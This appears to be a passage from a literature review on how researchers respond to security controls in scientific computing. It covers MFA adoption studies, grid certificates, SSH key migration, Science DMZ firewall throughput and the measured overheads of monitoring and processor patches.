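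Some developers on one project also distrusted password managers. They needed a safe way to share passwords within the team, but feared that the company behind the password manager could read them, or that an intruder who broke into it would get them all at once. These objections are about security, not effort. Their merit depends on how the team shares passwords now. If developers email passwords to each other, a password manager would almost certainly be safer.

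Warnings about security flaws can also overwhelm people. About half of the projects had some process for learning about flaws in the outside code they used. One project said it did not receive these warnings because there were too many. A project that depends on hundreds of libraries might get constant alerts, few of which affect it. Software that showed only the serious ones would probably help more than reminding people to read them all.

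The 2020 survey is weak evidence that researchers are content with the restrictions they work under. In the written answers, only three respondents called restrictions difficult to work with, and Adams and colleagues took this as a sign that people might be comfortable with existing policies. However, no question was about whether security was a burden. The open questions were about why trustworthy data matter, what happens without them and which tools people would like. Many respondents also had jobs running the systems the restrictions apply to.

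The few complaints were strongly worded. According to one comment, two-factor login, VPNs and firewalls made it "almost impossible to work outside of my office". The survey ran during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when many researchers could not work in their offices. Some respondents also could not imagine that anyone would want to corrupt their data or systems. But in May 2020, while the survey was open, attackers spread ransomware through Michigan State University's physics and astronomy department. They got in through a flaw in the university's VPN, which was itself a security control. Milewicz and colleagues write that the attack temporarily halted between 50% and 70% of research activities, and that some groups lost years of data.

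Another respondent argued more carefully that security policy concentrated on people who might alter scientific data, when intruders really wanted the server for more lucrative crimes. The dating frauds described earlier are an example of such crimes. The respondent thought the resulting requirements were starting to make servers prohibitively expensive to manage. But Adams and colleagues point out that anyone who controls a server can also tamper with what is on it.

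One respondent asked for software that would check the security of people's devices without limiting their control of those devices or their access to the network. This suggests that at least some people in research computing distinguish between inspecting a machine and locking its user out, both of which endpoint detection and response software can do.

These comments fit several of the theories. Dislike of two-factor login probably comes from the effort it takes, while the server complaint is about controls that seem to serve the wrong purpose. None of the comments that Adams and colleagues published appealed to academic freedom. But the survey was about whether scientific data are reliable, and a question about monitoring or publication rules might have prompted that objection.

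### Safety rules and security rules

The 2022 study of major facilities covered operational technology, meaning computers that sense or control physical things. In science this includes the motors that move a telescope, the winches on a research ship and the cooling in a computer room. The equipment can injure people, and Adams and colleagues found that every facility took safety extremely seriously. The operators understood the risks thoroughly and had policies and procedures for handling them.

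The facilities took the security of their ordinary IT seriously but had few written rules for securing their instruments. People relied on habits and assumptions instead, with a few exceptions, mostly at facilities that dealt with other government agencies or export controls. Nobody described themselves as an expert in instrument security.

The same operators who have few rules to keep a winch from being hacked follow strict rules to prevent winch accidents, so they clearly don't object to rules as such. Part of the explanation may be that everyone can see why the safety rules exist, and that the people who follow them are often the ones who would get hurt. A break-in is harder to picture. The comparison is imperfect, though, because most major facilities have a dedicated safety specialist but can't afford one for security. With similar staffing, they might handle security much more like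 safety.

Security rules written for office computers can also be wrong for instruments. Instruments often last 15 to 30 years, while their manufacturers may stop issuing updates long before that or go out of business. Installing an update can mean shutting down the instrument for a significant time. A rule that every machine must have the latest software is therefore sometimes impossible to follow. Adams and colleagues found that the teams who ran instruments often had little contact with IT security teams, and warned that instruments might end up under unsuitable rules as a result. The two groups mostly worked in separate parts of the organisation and did not fully understand each other's systems, though both wanted to talk more.

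Many facilities protected their instruments by isolating them, for example by keeping them off the network. Isolation requires very little daily work from operators, which may be why they like it. It fails when someone connects the equipment for an update, and the equipment may have no other protection. The facilities also rarely set security requirements when they bought new equipment.

Operators were quite willing to impose controls on outsiders. More than one facility worried about manufacturers who had unrestricted remote access to their devices. Some gave manufacturers a separate connection, or installed updates from laptops that they kept offline. Much of the inconvenience of these measures fell on someone else, so we cannot infer from them how operators would react to similar limits on their own access.

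Visiting scientists are harder to control. They may join a ship for a two- or three-week cruise and connect their own laptops, phones and remotely operated vehicles to its network. Adams and colleagues ask how ship operators should assess and monitor this equipment, and how existing policies apply to it. A detailed inspection could take up a noticeable part of a cruise. None of the facilities had staff dedicated to adapting or enforcing security rules for instruments across the whole project, and a ship may have no spare bunk for such a person. The interviews give only the operators' view of these problems.

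### Researchers with confidential data

Trusted CI's 2020 study *An Examination and Survey of Data Confidentiality Issues and Solutions* draws on conversations with research IT leaders, data librarians, computer scientists and security professionals. It covers results kept secret only until publication, companies' proprietary information, and data under government regulation. Its advice to campuses covers the usability and usefulness of protected systems as well as their security.

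Data owners and computing providers can be reluctant to work with sensitive data, as can scientists who dislike restrictions. Peisert writes in *Trustworthy Scientific Computing* that the owners worry about the risks of sharing the data, and the providers worry about the risks of hosting it. A researcher who analyses a confidential dataset on a laptop may have asked for a better system and found that nobody would provide one.

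Other academics have questioned researchers directly. For *Protecting Sensitive Data Early in the Research Data Life Cycle*, Karcher, Secen and Weber (2023) interviewed 36 researchers in political science and in humanitarian aid and migration studies, fields which often involve collecting sensitive information far from any campus. The researchers frequently felt ill-prepared to manage this information. Smart and Tan (2022) surveyed PhD students at one university who did research on people, interviewed some of them, and reported results from 18. Smart and Tan write that universities concentrate on their legal duties, while the practical work of protecting participants often falls to the students. The students struggled to anonymise data properly, share them securely with other researchers and understand what the rules required. A survey presented at IASSIST (2025), a conference for data professionals,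 asked researchers how they personally define sensitive data and found common difficulties in planning how to share them.

The people in these studies mostly say they are unsure what to do, and they show little sign of objecting to data protection. A student who emails an interview transcript because the rules are confusing would look the same in an access log as one who knows the rules and ignores them. Clear instructions and a working storage service would probably help the confused student a lot.

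These researchers also have an unusually strong reason to care about security. They have often met the people in their data and promised to protect them, and a leak from a study of migrants could put someone in danger. An astronomer who has to use two-factor authentication on a shared cluster has made no such promise to the cluster's other users.

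## Login security: campus studies and supercomputing centres

Cluster operators can require multi-factor authentication (MFA) even from scientists who feel no duty to other users. The evidence about logins is better than for any other control, because computers record every attempt and several teams have compared those records with surveys. Most people at the universities they studied found MFA annoying but used it anyway. Personal certificates, an earlier attempt to give scientists a stronger login, went much worse, mainly because they left so much work to the user.

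### Personal certificates

In the early 2000s scientists began linking computing centres in different countries into "grids", so that one job could use machines at several sites. The sites needed a way to identify users they didn't know. They settled on the digital certificate, a file in which a trusted office, called a certification authority, vouches for someone's identity. Each certificate goes with a private key, a second file that only the user should have. Grid software uses the two together to prove the user's identity.

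Jensen and Viljoen (2005), in *Usability of the UK e-Science Certification Authority*, set out what a British researcher had to do to get one:

1. Open the authority's web page.
2. Choose a local registration office from a list.
3. Let the browser create and store a private key and send off a request.
4. Go to the registration office and prove their identity.
5. Wait for the office to approve the request.
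6. Wait for the authority to issue the certificate and send an email.
7. Download the certificate with the same browser that made the request.

Users made mistakes at several of these steps. Anyone who used a different browser for the last step got a useless file, because the private key was still in the first browser. Much grid software could not read a certificate stored in a browser, so users had to export the certificate and its key, and they might have to import both back into the browser to renew the certificate. Some users never noticed that they had to visit an office. The authority issued certificates only once each working day, because staff had to take the signing machine out of one safe and its key out of another.

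The helpdesk received 820 queries about certificates in 18 months, or roughly two for every five of the authority's live certificates, which numbered about 2,000. This count leaves out anyone who gave up without asking. Experts had trouble too. An administrator with 100 machines might need a certificate for each, and the registration office could not approve the requests together.

Users found ways round the difficulty of logging in to the grid. Slides from NCSA (2003), the supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, describe people copying their private keys to each system from which they used the grid. Each extra copy was another that could be stolen. According to NIST slides from 2009, British users complained about the effort, and many shared a single certificate on one machine. Certificates were issued to show which person did what, which is impossible when several people share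 one. Beckles, Haidar and colleagues (2009), in *Audited credential delegation*, warned that a difficult login either shuts people out or leads them to circumvent it in ways that probably make a break-in more likely.

The authority could not relax its rules, because most international projects would accept only one authority per country and would reject certificates from one they thought careless. British users were therefore doing work to satisfy agreements between institutions, which most users had never read. The journal article *Mechanisms for increasing the usability of grid security* (Beckles, Welch and Basney, 2005) addresses this problem.

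### Moving the work to the institutions

The lasting solution kept the certificates but no longer asked scientists to look after them. In *A Roadmap for Integration of Grid Security with One-Time Passwords*, Basney, Welch and Siebenlist (2004) proposed a central service run by professional staff. Users would log in with a one-time password, typically from a small hardware device, and receive a credential that expired after about eight hours. Staff would guard the long-term keys, watch for misuse and help anyone who forgot a password.

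Basney and colleagues acknowledged that the proposal had a weakness, because it required every site to trust every other site's service. If that trust failed to develop, a scientist might end up carrying a separate password device for each centre.

Federated login went further by letting researchers log in with their university accounts. *Federated Login to TeraGrid* (Basney, Fleury and Welch, 2010) describes such a system at TeraGrid, a network of supercomputing resources at eleven US sites and a forerunner of ACCESS. On the first login, and once a year after that, researchers entered their TeraGrid password as well as their campus one to link the two accounts. TeraGrid then created a short-lived certificate in the background.

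This shifted work to administrators. Some universities would share the necessary user identifier with any member of their federation, and others shared it when asked. Others wanted a local sponsor and a review, and some reviews stalled. A few universities reassigned old usernames within a year, which could have let a stranger into a former student's TeraGrid account. Basney and colleagues negotiated with each campus separately and had 27 working by early 2010.

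Researchers were slow to switch. TeraGrid announced the service to everyone in September 2009, but by the following February only 72 accounts, out of more than 4,500 researchers, were linked to a campus login. Most universities were not yet on the list, and the old password still worked, so people had little reason to change. This fits the evidence from the simulated bank account that habit strongly influences how people log in.

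CILogon later offered the same kind of service to many research projects. *CILogon*, a paper on its original design, explains that people could get a certificate with a university or Google account, so a national service no longer needed a large network of offices to check identities by hand. CILogon's operators have since stopped issuing certificates. They announced the plan in May 2023, explaining that subscribers had moved to newer kinds of digital token and that certificates were a significant expense. The collaboration that runs the LIGO gravitational wave detectors set 20 May 2025 as the date to stop using certificates. According to LIGO's *Retiring X.509 Credentials in favor of SciTokens*, its software staff could not keep supporting the old technology until the end of the observing run.

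Certificates therefore remained in use for years after users stopped having to handle them, until the operators dropped them. In the early 2000s, users seem to have disliked the errands and the file handling rather than the cryptography, since the cryptography stayed much the same.

Federated login lets researchers use a campus password to log in to a supercomputer, so the security of every facility that accepts campus accounts depends partly on whether universities protect those accounts with a second factor.

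### What students, faculty and staff thought of MFA

The main campus studies all looked at Duo, a commercial service that most people use by tapping "approve" on their phone after entering a password. It also accepts codes, phone calls and small hardware devices.

Colnago, Devlin and colleagues (2018), in *It's not actually that horrible*, studied the introduction of Duo two-factor authentication at Carnegie Mellon University, which has over 5,000 faculty and staff and about 15,000 students. All employees, including students with paid university jobs, had to enrol by April 2017. Enrolment was optional for other students. The researchers received 1,251 responses to a survey shortly before the deadline and 796 to another three months after it, and analysed more than a million login attempts. On the whole, people who had enrolled found Duo annoying but fairly easy to use, and thought it made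 their accounts safer.

At Brigham Young University, Dutson, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *Don’t punish all of us*, surveyed 4,275 people almost a year after the university adopted Duo. The answers were less friendly. While 56% called it easy to use, 86% called it annoying, and half would have preferred the university not to use it. Dutson and colleagues also separated faculty from other employees:

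| Average agreement (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Students | Faculty | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duo is easy to use | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| I feel annoyed when I have to use it | 4.4 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| It makes me feel more secure about my account | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| I would prefer the university not to use it | 3.6 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| **Share unable to get into their account at least once** | 49% | 62% | 31% |

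Faculty opinions were thus closer to those of students than to those of administrative staff. One possible reason is that faculty lost access twice as often as staff, and people who had lost access rated Duo worse on almost everything. Faculty were also more likely than staff to log in from personal and public computers. At Carnegie Mellon, people who logged in from more devices had more negative opinions.

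But Colnago and colleagues found that faculty and staff gave similar answers, and reported them as one group, so the difference may be specific to Brigham Young. Only around one person in eight or nine responded to each survey. Neither study separated doctoral students from undergraduates or scientists from other academics. The Brigham Young faculty are the closest these studies come to a sample of principal investigators, and they were lukewarm about Duo.

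Many people objected that their accounts held little worth protecting. Among people at Carnegie Mellon who had not yet enrolled, the most common reason was that their account did not need the extra security. Some Brigham Young students accepted a second factor for their financial pages but thought it excessive for homework. One said that anyone who wanted to do the student's assignments and submit them was welcome to. These users considered only their own losses, as the cost-benefit explanation predicts.

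A smaller group objected to using their own phones. Colnago and colleagues cite a study by Weidman and Grossklags (2017) of an academic institution that replaced its hand-held password devices with an app on employees' phones. Users liked the new system less, largely because they resented having to use a personal device for work. Only 2% of faculty and staff at Carnegie Mellon raised this objection, and no students did. The university there offered a free hardware device as an alternative. Brigham Young had one too, but when the researchers asked about it at the campus store, most employees had never heard of it.

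### Before and after, by choice and by order

People who had never used Duo expected it to be worse than users said it was. In the first Carnegie Mellon survey, after adjustment for age, gender and role, users' odds of rating Duo easier to use were about four times those of non-users, and their odds of rating it more annoying were about a quarter as high. The paper's title comes from a respondent who had expected Duo to be more painful than its protection was worth.

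Comparing users with non-users gives weaker evidence than surveying the same people before and after they enrolled. Those who expected to get on well with Duo probably signed up first. About 90% of the respondents had already enrolled, so the non-users were a small group and perhaps an unusually reluctant one. Opinions hardly changed after the first encounter. People who had used Duo for longer rated its ease and security very slightly lower, so a facility probably can't count on users coming to like a second factor.

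Requiring two-factor login greatly increased enrolment. By the deadline, about 75% of faculty and staff had signed up, compared with about 20% of students, many of whom could choose whether to enrol. Three months later, about half of the students had enrolled. Voluntary use was even lower elsewhere at the time. Colnago and colleagues cite reports that fewer than 10% of Google accounts and fewer than 1% of Dropbox users had two-factor login.

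Making enrolment mandatory affected attitudes less than the researchers had expected. Before the deadline, people who would probably have to enrol rated Duo much like everyone else. Afterwards, those who had been required to enrol had 2.4 times the odds of agreeing more strongly that it was annoying, and they were also less likely to call it easy. This may be partly resentment and partly self-selection, since people who dislike a control seldom volunteer for it.

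University and company managers often worry that users will revolt against two-factor login. Colnago and colleagues mention interviews with firms that had adopted it, whose representatives reported little resistance once it was compulsory, although officials had feared an outcry. The campus studies suggest the same. Half of the Brigham Young respondents wished that Duo would go away, but they were still using it almost a year later. They had little choice if they wanted to get their grades or payslips, and scientists who need a supercomputer are in the same position.

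Colnago and colleagues stress that experience with Duo led some people to add a second factor to other accounts, but it also discouraged others. Of the 133 respondents who had added one elsewhere, 34%, or about 45 people, said Duo had influenced them. Of the 663 who had not, 16%, or about 106 people, said Duo had influenced that decision, most commonly because of bad experiences. A clumsy compulsory login may therefore discourage more people from adopting the next control than it encourages, which is roughly consistent with the idea of a compliance budget.

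### Seconds and failures

Extra time was one of the most common complaints in both surveys, but most people seem to lose very little. Reynolds, Samarin and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical Measurement of Systemic 2FA Usability*, analysed 37.5 million log records from the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign and the University of California, Berkeley. They estimated the time spent by combining the number of logins with earlier measurements of how long each method takes, such as 11.8 seconds for a phone prompt and 20.8 for a call. The average was 22.7 minutes per user per year at Illinois and 15.6 at Berkeley, though they estimated that most users spent about ten minutes a year.

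Some people log in far more often than average, and computational scientists are likely to be among them. About 35% of Illinois users logged in less than once a month, but one Brigham Young respondent worked on servers all day and went through Duo "at least 20-30 times". Answering 25 phone prompts a day, 220 days a year, would take about 18 hours a year. This respondent had never noticed the checkbox that makes Duo remember a computer for 30 days, and another took three months to learn about it.

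Failed logins may matter more than the seconds a login takes. Reynolds and colleagues found that more than one in 20 second-factor attempts failed or ended before completion. The Illinois figures imply about 90 attempts per user per year, so an average user would have four or five failures a year. Most people logged in successfully within about a minute of a failure, but for 20% of users the next successful login usually came hours or days later. Some of them may have had no need to try again sooner, but others had probably lost access to their work.

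Of the 1,806 people at Brigham Young who described losing access, 52% said their phone was at home, lost, out of battery or otherwise unavailable, and another 17% had no signal. One respondent worked in a laboratory with poor Wi-Fi and no mobile service, and had to run down the hall to answer calls from Duo. The Duo app can generate codes without any connection, but many users did not know this.

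At Carnegie Mellon, annoyance with Duo followed the same pattern. It rose with the number of devices people used and with how often their phone was out of reach, dead or forgotten. The researchers found no significant link between annoyance and how often people logged in. If that is right, a facility would gain more goodwill by offering spare hardware keys and quick help than by cutting the number of prompts. But the measure of login frequency was poor. Nearly half of the respondents reported using Duo a few times a month or less, while the university's logs showed that most users averaged more than one attempt a day.

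Cutting the number of prompts is also harder than it looks. Berkeley let Duo remember a computer for 30 days and Illinois did not let it remember computers at all, yet the two universities had very similar rates of second-factor logins. Other settings, such as how quickly a web session expires and how many separate login pages a university runs, affected the rate about as much. When Reynolds and colleagues simulated longer memory periods, each extension saved users less than the one before.

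Reynolds and colleagues found that enrolling new users caused more helpdesk work than anything else. This agreed with the Carnegie Mellon study and with one by Abbott and Patil (2020) at Indiana University Bloomington. Abbott and Patil surveyed 83, 195 and 287 people at three stages of the rollout, and examined 1,600 support calls and 90 million login records. At Carnegie Mellon, Duo accounted for about 24% of all helpdesk tickets in the month of the deadline.

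These studies date from when many people were new to MFA. *DuoLungo* (2026), which uses nine months of logs from 2,559 people at the University of California, Irvine, argues that older measurements of phone prompts are out of date because users are now accustomed to the prompts. The old complaints about setting up the app probably apply less today, but a dead battery is as much of a problem as it was then.

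### Changing how people reach a supercomputer

Most scientists log in to a supercomputer through SSH, a program that opens an encrypted connection to a remote machine. SciNet, the supercomputing centre at the University of Toronto, used to accept passwords for SSH logins. In October 2021 it began a pilot that replaced them with SSH keys. *Cybersecurity Training for Users of Remote Computing* (Ponce and van Zon, 2023) reports the weekly results.

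Like a grid certificate, an SSH key has a private file that stays on the user's own computer and a public counterpart that the supercomputer uses to check it. But users can create the pair with one command and upload the public half themselves, without visiting an office or waiting for approval.

In the week ending 10 October 2021, 38% of SciNet users were logging in with keys. The share reached 50% by the end of the month and 86% in mid-December, then fell to 78% in early January. It was 89% in the week before the centre switched off passwords on 22 January 2022. SciNet ran drop-in help sessions and occasional "brownouts", during which passwords temporarily stopped working. Ponce and van Zon credit this combination of pressure and help with a smooth transition.

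The figure for the final week had to be 100%, since no one could log in with a password, and it does not show how many people had stopped using the machine. The 89% is more informative because it shows that, after more than three months of warnings and training, about one user in nine had still not changed. Most of them probably changed only when they had to. The Carnegie Mellon deadline worked in much the same way.

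A key alone is not MFA, although Ponce and van Zon tell users to protect it with a passphrase. SciNet introduced a second factor more cautiously, requiring it for its own staff from June 2020 but leaving it optional for everyone else. In May 2023, after taking part in national pilot projects, SciNet moved to Duo. Because its users come from many institutions, it could not rely on the University of Toronto's system and needed its own. Scientists with accounts at several centres may therefore have several second factors to manage, though they can sometimes use one app for all of them.

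### Jobs that run without anyone present

Much scientific computing consists of jobs that wait in a queue, run for hours and fetch or send files on their own. These jobs may start in the middle of the night, when nobody is available to approve a login. Basney and colleagues found that such jobs made up a significant proportion of TeraGrid's work and that login through a web browser did not suit them.

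Separating the researcher's login from the program's let researchers keep a strict login without being present for every step. The researcher signed in once, received a temporary certificate, and passed a limited version of it to the job, which used it to reach other machines on the researcher's behalf.

Choosing how long a temporary certificate should last is difficult. An eight-hour lifetime limits what a thief can do with a stolen certificate, but a job may wait in the queue for longer. The grid community consulted its users and set a maximum of one million seconds, or about twelve days, for these certificates. Some services run continuously and need longer-lasting credentials. At LIGO, operators of automated "robot" services could request a stored key file that let the program obtain new certificates by itself.

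When a centre exempts an automated program from two-factor login, a credential stored on disk is enough to log in, so an intruder who copies it gets the same access as the program. The centre can reduce the damage by giving the program only the permissions it needs and accepting the credential only from certain machines. Refusing all exemptions would probably be worse, because researchers who have to move data every night would look for another way to do it and might leave a personal session open for days.

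Controls meant to stop password guessing also interfere with automated work. Ponce and van Zon explain that computing centres temporarily block addresses that connect too often, even when every login succeeds. A script that copies thousands of files one at a time can trigger the block. If a laboratory shares one internet address, its other members lose access as well. They advise users to pack the files into a single archive first, which is easy for users who know about the rule.

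### After a break-in

A serious incident might make scientists more willing to accept stricter logins. Two waves of intrusions offer some evidence on whether this happens, although no one surveyed users before and after either wave.

In 2004 intruders used stolen passwords to get into several research computing sites, and they reached TeraGrid. In April of that year, Basney, Welch and Siebenlist wrote that such attacks were leading many sites to consider one-time passwords. No one had yet documented the misuse of a grid certificate, but the three thought it prudent to change how people stored certificates.

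In 2010 TeraGrid researchers could still log in with a reusable password, but the administrators of its new federated login server had to use one-time passwords. The administrators were few and worked for the organisation that set the rule, and an intruder with one of their accounts could have done far more harm than one with a researcher's account.

The second wave came in May 2020, when intruders used stolen login details to break into supercomputing centres in several European countries. The centres shut down, and researchers lost access while staff dealt with the break-ins. The following month, SciNet began requiring its own staff to use MFA. The timing may be a coincidence, and Ponce and van Zon do not link the two events. SciNet again left ordinary users a choice, and it started to phase out their passwords only 16 months later.

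In both cases, operators tightened security on their own logins before the scientists'. They may have feared complaints, or they may have decided that privileged accounts mattered most and that thousands of users would need time and help. The campus evidence suggests that any fear of complaints was exaggerated.

An incident probably does help to make the threat believable. Only 23% of the Brigham Young respondents were concerned that someone might break into their university account, and one argued that nobody they knew had ever had a problem with the university's security. Carnegie Mellon adopted Duo without waiting for a disaster, because phishing attempts were increasing and other universities had had good experiences with MFA. Enrolment among faculty and staff rose sharply after the provost, the university's chief academic officer, emailed everyone to explain the decision.

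## Measured slowdowns: firewalls, data transfer and software on compute nodes

Firewalls, monitoring software and security patches mostly slow down scientists' machines, whereas multi-factor authentication takes up the scientists' own time. Engineers can measure machine slowdowns directly, so complaints about them are easier to check than most. The size of the slowdown depends heavily on the kind of work, because the same control can leave one task unaffected and nearly double the time another takes.

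### Why firewalls slow large transfers

A firewall inspects traffic entering or leaving a network and blocks whatever its rules do not allow. In *The Science DMZ*, Dart, Rotman and colleagues (2013) explain why ordinary firewalls handle scientific data poorly. Most of the team worked for ESnet, the US Department of Energy's research network.

Many firewalls contain several slow processors that together match the speed of the network connection. This works well in an office, where many people each send a little data. A scientific transfer is a single large stream that arrives in bursts. If it averages 200 megabits per second between two computers with gigabit connections, it consists of short bursts at close to a gigabit per second, with pauses in between. The processor handling the stream can't keep up with a burst, so the firewall holds the waiting packets (the small units in which networks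 carry data) in a buffer. Office traffic needs only a small buffer, but a burst from a scientific transfer can overfill it, and the firewall then drops packets.

The lost packets do less harm than the sender's reaction to them. Most scientific transfers use TCP, the standard internet method for delivering data reliably. TCP sends lost packets again, but it also treats the loss as a sign of congestion, cuts its sending rate sharply and then raises it slowly. The Mathis equation gives the resulting limit:

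rate ≤ (*M* / *T*) × (1 / √*p*)

where *M* is the maximum segment size, or the most data one packet can carry, *T* is the round-trip time, or how long a packet takes to reach the other end and an acknowledgement takes to come back, and *p* is the share of packets lost.

Suppose that each packet carries 1,460 bytes (11,680 bits), the round trip takes 50 milliseconds, and the network loses one packet in 22,000. Dividing the packet size by the round-trip time gives 233,600 bits per second. Multiplying that by the square root of 22,000, about 148, gives a limit of about 35 megabits per second. At that rate, 10 terabytes take about 27 days to transfer, compared with about 2.2 hours on a 10-gigabit-per-second path without packet loss.

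The loss rate in this example comes from a failing ESnet router card in 2012, not from a firewall, but TCP reacts the same way to packet loss from either. At full load the card would have dropped only 37 packets a second, and the router's own error monitoring did not report the losses.

Distance makes the problem much worse. With a round trip of one millisecond, the same loss would allow 1.7 gigabits per second. A network engineer who tests the firewall from across campus may therefore find little wrong, while a collaborator across the country waits weeks for data.

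The 27-day figure is for a single connection with ordinary packets. Larger packets of about 9,000 bytes, which ESnet used in its tests, would cut it to a little over four days, and many transfer programs open several connections at once. But one ordinary connection could fill the 10-gigabit path only if the network lost no more than about one packet in 1.8 billion.

### The Science DMZ

Dart and colleagues propose moving large transfers away from the general firewall and into a Science DMZ. A DMZ, or demilitarised zone, is a part of a network outside the protected internal network that outsiders can reach. The Science DMZ is a version for research data.

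A Science DMZ, a part of the campus network built for large research data transfers, sits next to the router that connects the university to the outside world. Data pass through as few devices as possible, which leaves fewer places for packets to get lost and makes faults easier to find. Email, payroll and web browsing stay behind the ordinary firewall.

The data travel through dedicated computers called data transfer nodes, which have fast storage and run only a few transfer programs. Administrators do not install email or document software on them, partly to keep their speed consistent and partly because a machine with few programs is easier to defend.

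An access control list on the router replaces the firewall and specifies which outside addresses may connect to which services. Intrusion detection software monitors traffic for signs of attack. Another machine regularly tests the connection to other institutions for lost packets and low speeds. Dart and colleagues consider this testing essential because many scientists do not know what speed to expect, so a fault can go unreported for months.

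#### Measured gains

Several sites reported large improvements:

| Transfer | Before | After | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather data from the supercomputing centre NERSC to NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency | 1–2 megabytes per second | About 395 megabytes per second | New transfer machine and software, and a path around the firewall |
| Nuclear physics data between NERSC and Oak Ridge | More than a working day for a 33-gigabyte file | 200 megabytes per second, or under three minutes for such a file | Dedicated transfer machines at both centres |
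| Traffic between Penn State and a Virginia Tech institute | About 50 megabits per second | Nearly 5 times faster inbound and 12 times outbound | One firewall setting |

NOAA wanted to bring back about 170 terabytes. This would have taken 2.7 to 5.4 years at the old speed and about five days at the new one. But the team replaced the machine, the software and the network path at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from avoiding the firewall. The Oak Ridge figures do not isolate the firewall's effect either.

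The Penn State case is better evidence that a firewall caused the delay, although the firewall didn't do so by dropping packets. A security setting altered the part of each packet that sets how much data the sender may have in transit at once. This limited the sender to 64 kilobytes, when a gigabit connection with a 10-millisecond round trip needed 1.25 megabytes to reach full speed. Engineers turned off the setting and kept the firewall. Network records showed that many other users had been losing speed too.

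Slow transfers can also have causes unrelated to security. Physicists at the University of Colorado were already using a research network outside the campus firewall when their speeds dropped. The cause was a network switch that could not handle traffic from many machines at once. A scientist with slow transfers might easily blame a firewall, so it makes sense to measure before removing one.

#### Does it weaken protection?

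Dart and colleagues argue that moving a valuable machine outside the firewall removes very little protection if the machine only transfers data. To let a transfer program through a firewall, an administrator usually enters the addresses of the two computers and the port numbers the program uses. The firewall does not inspect the contents of the transfer in any depth, and a router can apply the same rule without slowing the data.

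This argument is convincing as long as the machine only transfers data. It would be much weaker if a laboratory also put a website or a database on the machine because it had the fastest connection on campus. Dart and colleagues measured speeds, not break-ins, so their claim about protection rests on reasoning alone.

Teaching material from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (2016) describes the underlying choice as studying particular risks or imposing broad controls. The Science DMZ takes the first approach and can be adapted to confidential data. *The medical science DMZ* describes a version that handles large medical datasets, complies with privacy law, and includes packet-filtering firewalls and intrusion detection.

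NSF began paying for Science DMZs on university campuses in 2012, and the first round of grants produced about 20. Researchers have a good reason to accept this kind of security, since it gives them faster transfers.

### Security software on compute nodes

A cluster is made up of many computers, called compute nodes, that often work on one job together. Prout, Reuther and colleagues (2024), in *HPC with Enhanced User Separation*, point out that a few extra milliseconds hardly matter when someone loads a web page but can seriously slow a job whose nodes constantly exchange data. They run the supercomputing centre at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research laboratory, which has published some of the most useful measurements. (HPC stands for high-performance computing.)

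Much security software runs when a program makes a request to the operating system, such as to open a file or start a network connection. The measured slowdowns differ mostly because programs that handle thousands of small files make many such requests, while programs that mainly calculate make few.

#### Monitoring

*Arhuaco* (2018) describes a research tool that records programs' requests to the operating system and looks for signs of attack. Its developers tested it on jobs from ALICE, a particle physics experiment at CERN. Monitoring added at most about 2.5% to the running time, and the containers that isolated the jobs from each other added up to 8.6%. On a standard test of pure calculation, containers and monitoring together reduced speed by 0.5%.

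*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a more recent prototype that monitors AI agents on a supercomputer. When the researchers timed file operations separately, opening a file took 24% longer with monitoring and reading one took 28% longer. Whole jobs slowed much less, by 0.33% if they mostly calculated and 3.87% if they mostly read and wrote data. The overhead stayed below 5% in 14 of the 16 configurations tested.

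In both studies, developers tested their own tools on a narrow range of jobs, but the results are consistent in showing that monitoring need not slow a calculation much. A biologist whose program opens a million small files has more reason to complain than a physicist whose simulation runs for hours without using the disk.

#### Separating users

Computers inside a cluster traditionally accept connections from each other freely, so one user's program can sometimes reach another's. Prout, Arcand and colleagues (2016), in *Enhancing HPC Security with a User-Based Firewall*, tested a firewall that checks who owns the programs at both ends of a connection. It allows the connection if the programs belong to the same user or to an approved group.

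The firewall checks a connection only when it opens, so it made no noticeable difference to large transfers. But opening 1,000 connections and sending a single byte over each took about 90% longer with the firewall. An add-on that identified the programs in advance reduced the slowdown to about 35% for smaller numbers of connections. Few real programs behave like this test, though some open many short connections.

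The laboratory has since separated users in other ways. The system hides each user's programs and queued jobs from other users, gives each compute node to one person at a time, and clears the memory of graphics processors between users. Users can share files only through project groups that staff create and a project leader supervises. According to Prout and colleagues, hiding users' programs had already protected the system from a flaw in its scheduling software when the flaw became public in 2020.

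They give no new timings for these measures. They acknowledge that some users may find the project groups bureaucratic, but call this a chance to teach people about licences and data rules. A scientist who has to wait for a new group before showing a colleague a file may not see it that way. Tests of computing speed would not detect this delay, but waiting for permissions led many of the energy company's employees to share passwords.

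#### Patches that slow the processor

In January 2018 the public learned of Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in most modern processors that can let one program discover data belonging to another. In *Measuring the Impact of Spectre and Meltdown*, Prout, Arcand and colleagues (2018) timed several kinds of work before and after installing the fixes.

On standard Linux, applying all the fixes slowed an image-processing program by 21% and the training of a small neural network by 16%. Almost all of the slowdown came from an update to the processor's built-in instructions, and it remained when the software fixes were switched off. A centre that trusted all its users therefore could not easily avoid the slowdown if it needed the processor update for another reason.

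NOAA had received 14.5 million processor-hours for its weather project. If every job took 21% longer, an allocation of that size would lose the equivalent of about 2.5 million hours of work. A 2.5% overhead, the highest in the ALICE tests, would lose about 350,000 hours.

The fixes slowed programs that wrote one byte at a time by about 50% on a local disk and 33% on shared storage. Prout and colleagues chose this test as a worst case, but they say their centre runs a lot of inefficient code because researchers write much of it for a single use. They tested one processor model at one centre, so newer machines may behave quite differently.

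Some industries found the slowdown unacceptable, according to the laboratory's 2024 paper, and Linux developers added a switch that turns the fixes off. This is a fairly clear case of people rejecting a control because of a measured slowdown.

#### Why overheads do not add up neatly

*COMMAND* (2022), which discusses how to verify the resources a system devotes to security, argues that the total slowdown from several defences cannot be reliably calculated from their individual slowdowns, because defences interact with each other and with the machine. Three controls that each slow a machine by 4% may therefore slow it by more or less than the roughly 12.5% expected from compounding.

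Several modest controls can together cause a serious slowdown, even if each supplier's figures are accurate. In the Lincoln Laboratory tests, the Spectre and Meltdown fixes slowed new network connections by 15% without the user-based firewall and 21% with it. On a version of Linux with extra security features, the slowdown was 15% without the firewall and 67% with it. An administrator who had tested each control separately would not have predicted the combined effect.

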